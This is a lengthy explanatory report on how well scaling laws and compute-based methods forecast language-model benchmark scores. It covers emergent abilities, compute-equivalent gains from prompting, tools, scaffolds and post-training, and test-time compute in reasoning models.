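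Whole-test scores can hide inverse scaling on individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The share of such problems ranged from 3.9 percent in the science and maths part of MMLU to 11.3 percent in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The pattern appeared in four model families, including Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. Some such problems would appear by chance in any large collection, so these percentages are better read as upper estimates.

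### The same scores on a different axis

Researchers can compare models' losses only when they measure them on the same text. For models trained on different data, they choose a validation text, a sample kept out of training, and measure every model's loss on it. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of validation text can determine which training data looks better.

They compared Gadre's C4 models with the RedPajama models on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The RedPajama models scored higher at the same loss on web pages from C4, but the C4 models scored higher when loss was measured on source code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups lay on a single curve when loss was measured on the web pages, but the C4 models looked much better when it was measured on code.

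Every plot showed the same models and test scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. The conclusions probably differed because C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly even when it predicts English well. When the horizontal axis is loss on code, such a model's test scores look high for its loss. A developer using one of these plots to choose training data could reach either conclusion, depending on the plot.

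The details of the test matter too. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a separate project that compares training datasets. Lourie's team took 200 of its checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on C4 so that both sets of results shared an axis. Three tasks showed clearly different trends:

- CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices, and the two projects also used different prompts and model designs.
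- BoolQ scores had a visible trend in Gadre's results and none in DataDecide's, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to appear.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

A label such as "trendless" can therefore reflect the experiment as much as the task. Sometimes the test is faulty. Lourie's team excluded SIQA, which asks about social situations, from their analysis because the version in Gadre's testing software marked incorrect answers as correct.

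### Why accuracy drifts away from loss

Even with perfect test software, multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason in five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

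1. The model gives the right answer a probability, in competition with everything else it could have written. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss on that question.
2. The testing software ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The software marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the result at each stage correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the correlation for the logarithm of the right answer's probability was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. After the rescaling in step 2, it was above 0.75 for only 40 percent. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Across benchmarks and families, and with three ways of measuring correlation, it weakened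 in this same order in at least 82 percent of comparisons.

The link weakens in step 2 because that is where the wrong answers enter the calculation. Suppose a smaller and a larger model answer the same four-option question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of one wrong answer | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.05 | 0.05 |
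| Loss on the right answer (nats) | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Right answer's share of the four options | 44% | 40% |
| Result | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer and still gets the question wrong. It assigns more probability to both answers and less to text that isn't among the options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

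Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score doesn't change if both are much less likely than the right answer, but the model's answer can switch between right and wrong if one of them is almost as likely. These effects don't cancel out as random measurement errors do. To forecast accuracy from first principles, a researcher would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The team thinks this may be feasible but did not attempt it.

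Meta avoided the problem with Llama 3 by fitting a curve from likelihood to accuracy on models that were already trained. That works as long as new models assign probability to wrong answers in the same way those models did. The explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests. When a model must write a proof or a program, there is no short list of wrong answers to track, and the main difficulty is that one mistake can spoil a long answer.

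### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described the breakthrough pattern well before Lourie's count. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and listed dozens of examples. In one example, GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP.

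Their best example for forecasters is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even when trained with around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested a different one. Google then trained PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored above chance. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have missed this improvement, and the developers' explanation was also wrong.

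Some methods for improving a model's performance also had thresholds. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Tests on smaller models would have suggested that the technique didn't help.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as writing that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers, such as the 50-move task described earlier, makes steady progress look sudden. When the three researchers switched to measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. They allowed that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase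 Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports finding one in small models.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was improving even while the scores were flat. But they didn't think scoring could explain every jump, because some occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also couldn't use the improving loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

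Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply to the 2023 argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

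On the two multiple-choice exams, the threshold remained when Du's team replaced accuracy with two smoother measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. The 2023 paper had used it to show smooth progress, but Du and colleagues pointed out that it can improve without any gain in ability. On a four-option exam, a model that has learned nothing about the questions gets a Brier score of 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, and 0.75 if it always gives each option 25 percent.

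The later survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the view that some thresholds are real. It says the choice of metric doesn't explain the jumps in scores on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and transcribing phonetic symbols. It also criticises a statistic the 2023 paper used to detect emergence. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the statistic would fall below the paper's cutoff, though most people would call that a jump.

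*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested the role of chance by repeating the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting point and the order of its data. On an addition task, the results formed two separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. One run can therefore make a breakthrough while another with the same compute doesn't, and a developer that can afford only one large run won't know in advance which result it will get.

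Wei warned that flat scores in small models don't show whether or when a larger model will succeed, and that has held up. The 2023 argument about metrics also holds for many of the sharpest jumps, and OpenAI used the same idea when it averaged the logarithms of pass rates to forecast GPT-4's coding performance. But a smooth measure can still be hard to predict. The 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, which Rylan Schaeffer also led, found that the wrong answers destroyed the link between scores and compute, and that using the Brier score restored little of it.

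Du's finding makes loss a better marker of emergence than model size or compute. But it doesn't help much in predicting the next breakthrough, because nobody knows where a threshold is until some model has passed it. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to Du's text and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with, say, the 1.94 that the Chinchilla formula gives. The scores in Du's plots bend upwards and then climb gradually, so the rest of the curve may be easier to extrapolate once a few models have passed the threshold.

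### How much weight the 39 percent can bear

One reply to Lourie's team is that developers often care about average scores, which are more predictable. This is a good answer for a company choosing between two training recipes. It is less helpful to someone interested in one ability, such as finding security flaws in software, because the forecast for that ability can be badly wrong even when the forecast for the average is accurate.

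Another reply is that careful experiments do better. Krajewski and colleagues concluded from their 12 tests that benchmark accuracy "scales predictably with training compute". This is compatible with the result from Lourie and colleagues, because Krajewski's team kept its data and methods fixed and dropped runs that were close to guessing, while Lourie's team counted every task, including those on which small models had hardly begun to improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of the field, reporting that accuracy often follows a simple law under controlled conditions, but that extending the laws from loss to tasks has in general been much noisier. It also cites evidence that training models on the test tasks makes their scores look more predictable. Lourie and colleagues describe the laws as unreliable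 "under current practice" and think better methods may fix this.

The models were also small. Gadre's largest run, with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, used about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the compute of Llama 3's flagship. Many tasks that looked trendless at that scale may well show a clear trend among larger models, as MMLU does. But scaling laws are meant to forecast large models from small ones, so they are much less useful if the trend appears only in models that are already expensive to train.

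The strongest reply is that the formulas may be at fault. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a January 2026 paper that shares all three authors with the 46-task study, replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 public training runs. The network takes a new model's scores from the first 20 percent of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the later scores. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for the standard S-shaped law, even though the researchers gave the S-shaped law the model's true future loss. The table shows the average errors in points for four of the tests. The first column of errors is for a baseline that always predicts the test's average score in the earlier runs.

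| Test | Always the average | S-shaped law | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The network also did well on 13 tasks withheld from its training. It picked the better of two training runs 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the S-shaped law. On BoolQ, though, it was not much better than always predicting the average.

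About 90 percent of the improvement came from using a flexible model that takes the earlier scores as input, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the earlier scores didn't help. So the network works mostly by predicting later scores from earlier ones, and does little to make loss a better predictor of scores. It also can't forecast scores before training starts, and the researchers have tested it only on classification tasks.

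*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) replaces the general loss with a measure closer to the task. The researchers give a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each step, for example how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step, so this measure starts to improve before the score does.

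The ARC Challenge forecast described earlier was one of ten that used the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The new measure had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. It was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On ARC Easy it was off by 4.9 points and the loss curve by 0.1, while on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 and the compute curve by almost nothing.

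A combination of such measures did better at comparing finished models. Its rankings of 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. The models came from six families and had gone through different kinds of post-training. Ranking them this way required access to each finished model and a set of expert solutions.

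## A 2023 survey that converted add-ons into training compute

The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 covered a model working by itself, but people also give models tools, scaffolds and extra attempts. To account for these additions, a forecaster needs to express their effect in the same unit as training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to do this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results for more than a dozen techniques, such as giving a model a calculator or asking it to reason step by step, and estimated how much more training compute would have raised the scores by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much training compute, and many to more than 20 times. Adding a technique typically took less than 1 percent of the original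 training compute.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has since presented these figures to policymakers, comparing the typical improvement to five times more pre-training. The individual estimates behind the figures are much less certain than this comparison suggests.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The survey measures each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match that improvement. The calculation has four steps.

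1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to score p*.
4. Divide. The gain is C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers divide each model's compute between size and data in the best ratio. Otherwise the comparison mixes the benefit of the technique with the performance lost to bad training decisions.

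Step 3 is the hard one because developers seldom train the model needed for the comparison. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. They usually looked for a case in which a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had used 20 times the compute, the gain was at least 20. When they found no such pair but had scores for models of several sizes, they fitted a curve to the scores and used it to estimate C′.

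An invented example shows what a gain does to a forecast. Suppose that accuracy on some test follows this curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (log₁₀C − 25)))

The slope is 1.5, and a model reaches 50 percent at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24.5 FLOP scores 32 percent. An add-on with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 has the same effect as increasing training compute to 10^25.5 FLOP, so it raises the score to 68 percent. If developers increase training compute fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A forecaster who left out the add-on would therefore underestimate today's score by 36 points and predict the 68 percent score about 20 months too late.

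The gain depends on the slope as well as the add-on. If the slope were 0.5, a technique that raised the score from 32 to 68 percent would have a gain of 1,000 instead of 10, because extra training would improve the score less. A very large gain can therefore be a sign that scaling works badly on that test. Where larger models do worse, as on some of the inverse-scaling tasks, extra training compute might never match the add-on, and the gain would then be infinite.

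### Five kinds of improvement

The survey sorts the techniques into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data.

Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent as much compute as pre-training. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. On general question answering, it beat a model trained with seven times as much compute. It did not improve significantly at translation, even though it could use a translator.

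The main example of prompting is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, usually after being shown a few worked examples. Google's PaLM models come in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On GSM8K, chain of thought helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than upgrading to the 540-billion-parameter version did, a gain equivalent to about 9 times the training compute. The technique needs no training, but it makes answers up to ten times as long.

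Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that has a model write code, test it, reflect on what went wrong and explore several ways forward. On the HumanEval coding exercises, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. The survey estimated that GPT-4's undisclosed training compute was about ten times GPT-3.5's, so it counted LATS as equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training compute. It also estimated that LATS multiplied the running cost by 80, but *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, reports that the creators of LATS confirmed a multiplier of about 168.

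Verification means generating many solutions and submitting the one that a second model rates highest. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models to judge whether a solution to a GSM8K problem was right, using about 0.05 percent of the original training compute. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier rated them all. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer the same kind of problem directly. The gain was equivalent to using more than 26 times as much training compute.

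Minerva is the survey's example of a data improvement. Standard cleaning software strips many of the symbols out of mathematical papers, but Google kept them and fine-tuned PaLM on 118 gigabytes of the resulting text. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva then beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH's competition problems, so the gain was more than 67-fold. On GSM8K it was only about 5-fold. The fine-tuning took about 10 percent as much compute as pre-training, the largest one-time compute requirement in the survey.

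The table gives these and some of the survey's other estimates. The one-time cost is a share of the original training compute, and a running cost of 1 means answers take no more compute than before.

| Technique | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Tools | Over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
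| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS | Scaffolding | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 |
| Verification | Choosing | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Verification of each step | Choosing | About 8, on top of ordinary verification | 0.001% | 1 |
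| AlphaCode's selection methods | Choosing | About 6 on coding contests | 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Minerva | Data | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1 |
| Orca (explanations from a larger model) | Data | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (human examples and ratings) | Data | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

The estimates of one-time setup count only computation. Verifying each step appears to require almost none, but it relied on people checking 800,000 steps of reasoning. Even at five seconds a step, that is more than 1,000 hours of work.

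A technique that saves training compute may need more compute to run. The small GPT-3 model with verification needs about seven times as much computation per question as the large model answering once. But the large model takes so much more compute to train that the small one uses less in total until it has answered roughly 700 million questions (assuming 200 tokens per solution and two operations per parameter per token). The extra computation per question hardly matters to someone who needs a difficult result only once, but a company with millions of users may find it prohibitive.

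Extra attempts can substitute for a very large amount of training compute. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, generates many candidate programs for each problem. A version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates beat one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 candidates, although training the larger version took about 100 times as much compute.

### Weak baselines and narrow tests

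Some of these gains are large because the baseline models were weak. Google trained the largest PaLM on 780 billion tokens, only 1.4 per parameter, when the best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 20. The Chinchilla formula with its 2022 constants implies that a model with the best balance of parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. Against that baseline, the ninefold gain from chain of thought falls to about threefold.

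Davidson's team saw this problem and made a second estimate using two models from a different family, with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On seven tests, most of them less mathematical than the original ones, chain of thought had gains of only 1.2 to 2. On an eighth test, of algebra problems, the calculation gave a meaningless result because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

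The LATS estimate, a gain of more than 10, also depends partly on which paper's GPT-4 score the comparison uses. Lifland and colleagues found four papers that reported GPT-4's score on HumanEval with no scaffold, and the scores ranged from 67 to 87 percent. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9 percent, well above the lowest of these and about equal to the highest.

Researchers also tend to publish results on tests where their technique does well. More training usually helps with a wide range of tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A gain of 20 on one test therefore doesn't make a system as useful as 20 times the training compute would. InstructGPT's gain of over 3,900 was measured by asking people which answers they preferred, which is what its developers had trained it to improve.

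The calculation can't be done for many scaffolds. The survey describes an agent that searched the web, planned chemical syntheses and sent instructions to laboratory equipment. A bare language model can't operate the equipment, so more training compute wouldn't let it match the agent. Lifland and colleagues made the same point with an example that was still hypothetical when they wrote it. They said GPT-6 without internet access would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require taking actions online.

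Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the collection was informative about the typical gain. Averaging many estimates removes random errors, but not biases that push most of them the same way. Weak baselines and selective publication push the estimates up, while the use of lower bounds pushes them down by an unknown amount. The survey is good evidence that cheap techniques can improve performance as much as several times more training compute would on the tasks they suit, but poor evidence for a standard multiplier that a forecaster could apply to any model and any task.

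### What happens when developers combine them

Deployed systems use several techniques together, so a forecast needs their combined gain. Multiplying the separate gains quickly produces enormous numbers. Davidson's team suspected the true total would be much lower but had too little data to check.

Lifland and colleagues, working on risk assessment for the organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate the total anyway. They adjusted the survey's figures to an imagined average task, added more techniques, worked out a gain for each of the five kinds, and combined them with this formula:

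total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ to C₄ are the gains from the five kinds of add-on, with the largest first. M sets how well they combine. At M = 1 the gains multiply fully, and at M = 0 only the largest counts. The team set M to 0.6, mainly by judgement.

By this calculation, total gain grew tenfold a year, but other defensible values of M gave growth of 4 to 40 times a year. The totals are even more sensitive to M. By late 2023 the team's gains for the five kinds of add-on had reached 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula combines these into a total of about 1,200 if M is 0.3, about 45,000 if it is 0.6 and about 2.4 million if it is 0.8. The team wrote that "we do not want readers to take this number too seriously", and called for experiments.

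There must also be a limit to how much add-ons can improve a model. As the team pointed out, it would be practically impossible to find add-ons that made GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. For long-range forecasts, they tentatively recommended tracking the scores themselves instead of the compute-equivalent gain.

In a controlled experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, tested retrieval and self-consistency separately and together. In retrieval, software searches a large collection of text for passages relevant to the question. In this experiment, a second program re-ranked the results. In self-consistency, the model answers several times and submits its most common answer. The researchers converted the MMLU scores into training compute with a curve they had fitted to their own models.

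| Method | MMLU score | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.6% | 1 |
| Self-consistency | 75.3% | 2.1 |
| Retrieval | 77.7% | 3.6 |
| Both | 81.0% | 8.1 |
| Both, with more varied passages | 82.1% | 11.1 |

Multiplying the separate compute gains gives about 7.5, slightly less than the combined gain. In points, the combination gained 9.4, slightly less than the 9.8 from adding the separate gains. The two comparisons differ because the curve flattens near the top of the test, where each further point takes more training compute.

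This is better evidence than the survey had, and it goes against the expectation of steep diminishing returns. But it covers only one pair of techniques, and that pair is favourable because retrieval supplies missing information while self-consistency reduces random errors. Two techniques that correct the same mistakes would probably combine less well. The conversion is also approximate, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on far more text per parameter than the models used to fit the curve.

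### Can anyone predict the gains?

A forecaster also needs to know whether a technique that helps today's models will help the next ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested this by pooling public models from many developers. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in 77 models' scores on eight standard tests. The first, a general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent alone. Within a family of models, each factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but much faster in some families than in others.

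To put all the models on one axis, Ruan and colleagues estimated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one's capability. They fitted one S-shaped curve to GSM8K scores without chain of thought and another to scores with it. The fits used only the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, but predicted the scores of 30 larger models well. Predictions based on the models' actual training compute were less reliable.

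The two curves also show how the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. Each gain in the last column comes from matching a score on the upper curve to the point with the same score on the lower one.

| Training compute, in Llama 2 terms | Score without chain of thought | Score with chain of thought | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7% | 19% | 11 |
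| 10^24 FLOP | 18% | 64% | 83 |

The last figure is an extrapolation because it assumes the lower curve continues to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. But the gain from chain of thought clearly changes with training compute, so no single number describes it. Taking the most common of five answers has an implied gain of only 1.4 at 10^23 FLOP and 1.8 at 10^24.

Other techniques lose value as models improve. Fang and colleagues trained five models and let each one search the text collections it was trained on. The gain on MMLU rose from 5.3 for the smallest model to 7.2 for the next, then fell to 2.9 for the largest, which used 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 2.5 in the humanities and 6.2 in science and maths.

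Scaffolds may also be losing value. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that for capable models doing machine-learning engineering, adding search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to a plain coding session brought little benefit and often made results worse. The paper hypothesizes that developers now train models inside such sessions, so the models have already learned to plan, recover from failed steps and decide when to stop. If so, the models' own performance now includes part of the gains that scaffolds provided in 2023, and a forecaster who added those gains in full would count that part twice.

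*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which is about improvements to training itself, handles this problem by treating the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a constant. f(C) is the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed to match the old method's score. The survey instead measures how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the improved score. The two measures agree only when the gain is the same at every scale.

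Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models perform as agents on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to take many actions in a row. They fitted their curves to the weaker models and held back the top tenth for testing. On AgentBench, the forecasts for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were typically off by about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by 6 points. Programming skill, as measured by HumanEval, was the strongest predictor on both.

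The same method helped with some of the abilities that Wei's team had called emergent. On two-digit multiplication, forecasts for stronger models were typically off by 35 points when they used training compute and by 10 when they used the underlying factors. On questions in Persian, the error fell from 14 points to 6. The forecast curves, registered in May 2024, held up on 20 models collected by that September, including the largest Llama 3.1.

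This is the best evidence that forecasting remains possible despite add-ons. Once people have tried a technique on enough weak models, its effect on stronger ones can be quite regular. But the method works only for finished models, and Ruan's team covered only simple prompting and scaffolds, not fine-tuning or heavier use of test-time compute. Each agent benchmark tests models under a common set-up, so the forecasts indicate how a new model will do in existing software but can't account for techniques not yet invented. For that reason, Davidson's team proposed a safety buffer, so that precautions would start before a model's measured abilities became dangerous.

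### Equal training compute, unequal scores

If post-training and add-ons matter as much as the survey suggests, models with the same pre-training compute should score very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined this with about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 newly tested ones. Many are variants that different people made from the same base model, so they share the same pre-training compute.

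In one example, the best variant of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 83 percent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 48 percent on the hardest MATH problems. The second-best scores were 36 and 8 percent. The top variant has "Benchmaxx" in its name, and the researchers note that such isolated results can come from overfitting to the tests or from leaked questions, though they didn't investigate this one.

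To limit the influence of such outliers, the researchers estimated the score that 98 percent of models stay below at each level of compute. This ceiling follows an S-shaped curve. At 10^24 FLOP it is 54 percent on the hardest MATH problems and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than those trained with less, but the ceiling for post-trained models rose much more consistently. Pre-training compute is therefore a better guide to the scores developers can reach with a base model than to the score of any particular model.

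The researchers then fitted the ceiling to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of six tests, the share of new models above the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 2 percent. On maths, more new models than expected exceeded it. These checks cover only about three months ahead, but the ceilings moved much further over the whole period from 2022 to 2026. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of that rise may come from extra pre-training, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text.

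The difference between the two tests fits the rest of the evidence. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, base models were already close to the ceiling and larger models kept their advantage. Post-training raised scores a great deal on tests of maths and instruction following. A forecast from pre-training compute is therefore more likely to hold for a model's knowledge than for its problem-solving. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated a compute-equivalent gain of roughly tenfold from one form of post-training, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

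Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the spread in units of compute. They analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for each model's training compute, developer and release date, they found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Under the relationship they fitted, that is the difference between scoring 30 percent and 61 percent. On the hardest MATH problems, the factor was 186.

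The same paper contains the strongest case for forecasting from compute. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the best model of the first year and the best at the end, far more than the differences in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of these leading models' performance to compute. Over that period, compute was a good guide to how well the best model would do on a broad exam, but a much worse guide to how little compute a given score requires. Among major developers, the smallest amount of training compute that reached 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell by a factor of 50, or almost 8,000 with smaller developers included.

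Estimates of the general rate of such progress differ widely. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a reduction of 16 to 60 times per year from 2023 to 2025, including the effect of post-training. The two estimates use different tests and also measure different things. The lower figure is an average across models after separating out each developer's own advantage. The higher one follows only the models that set a new record for reaching a score with the least compute, so it includes gains from every developer's best methods and from any tuning to the test.

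## Reasoning models: one set of weights, many possible scores

The 2023 survey treated extra computation at the time of use as one add-on among several. About a year later, developers began training models to make use of it. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models that tend to do better on hard problems when they write out more reasoning. The same model, with its parameters fixed, therefore has a range of possible scores on one test. A forecast of its score is incomplete unless it states how much computation the model may use on each task.

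### From a score to a curve

OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions, called test-time compute. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes, and the points in each lay close to a straight line. *Scaling inference* describes the second chart as showing that accuracy rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute.

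OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the scale from the spacing and concluded that a hundredfold increase in test-time compute took o1 from roughly 20 percent to 80 percent. Ord also warned, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, that people misread such charts. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means the compute required grows exponentially as the score rises. If the first 30 points take ten times the compute, the next 30 take a hundred times the original amount.

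Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek explained how it trained its models. It first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3. Simple rules scored the model's answers for correctness and format, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for the same problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, recounts that R1 then added further training stages and started from a small set of prepared examples. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the pre-training compute. A forecaster who looked only at total training compute would hardly have noticed it.

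DeepSeek also compared two ways of making a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. One model went directly through large-scale reinforcement learning and scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. The other learned by imitating R1's answers, a method called distillation, and scored 72.6 percent. The models are the same size, so size can't explain the gap of more than 25 points.

R1 writes more on harder questions, but DeepSeek gave users no direct control over the length. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington added that control to a 32-billion-parameter model called s1. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 worked examples, which took about seven GPU-hours and cost a few tens of dollars. To make the model reason for longer, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". Accuracy rose with the length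 of the reasoning, much as in OpenAI's chart. Anyone who can download a model's weights can make such changes, so the developer's settings don't limit what other people will get out of it.

### Repeated attempts, and why they need a checker

A model can also use extra compute by trying again. Suppose that it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

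pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

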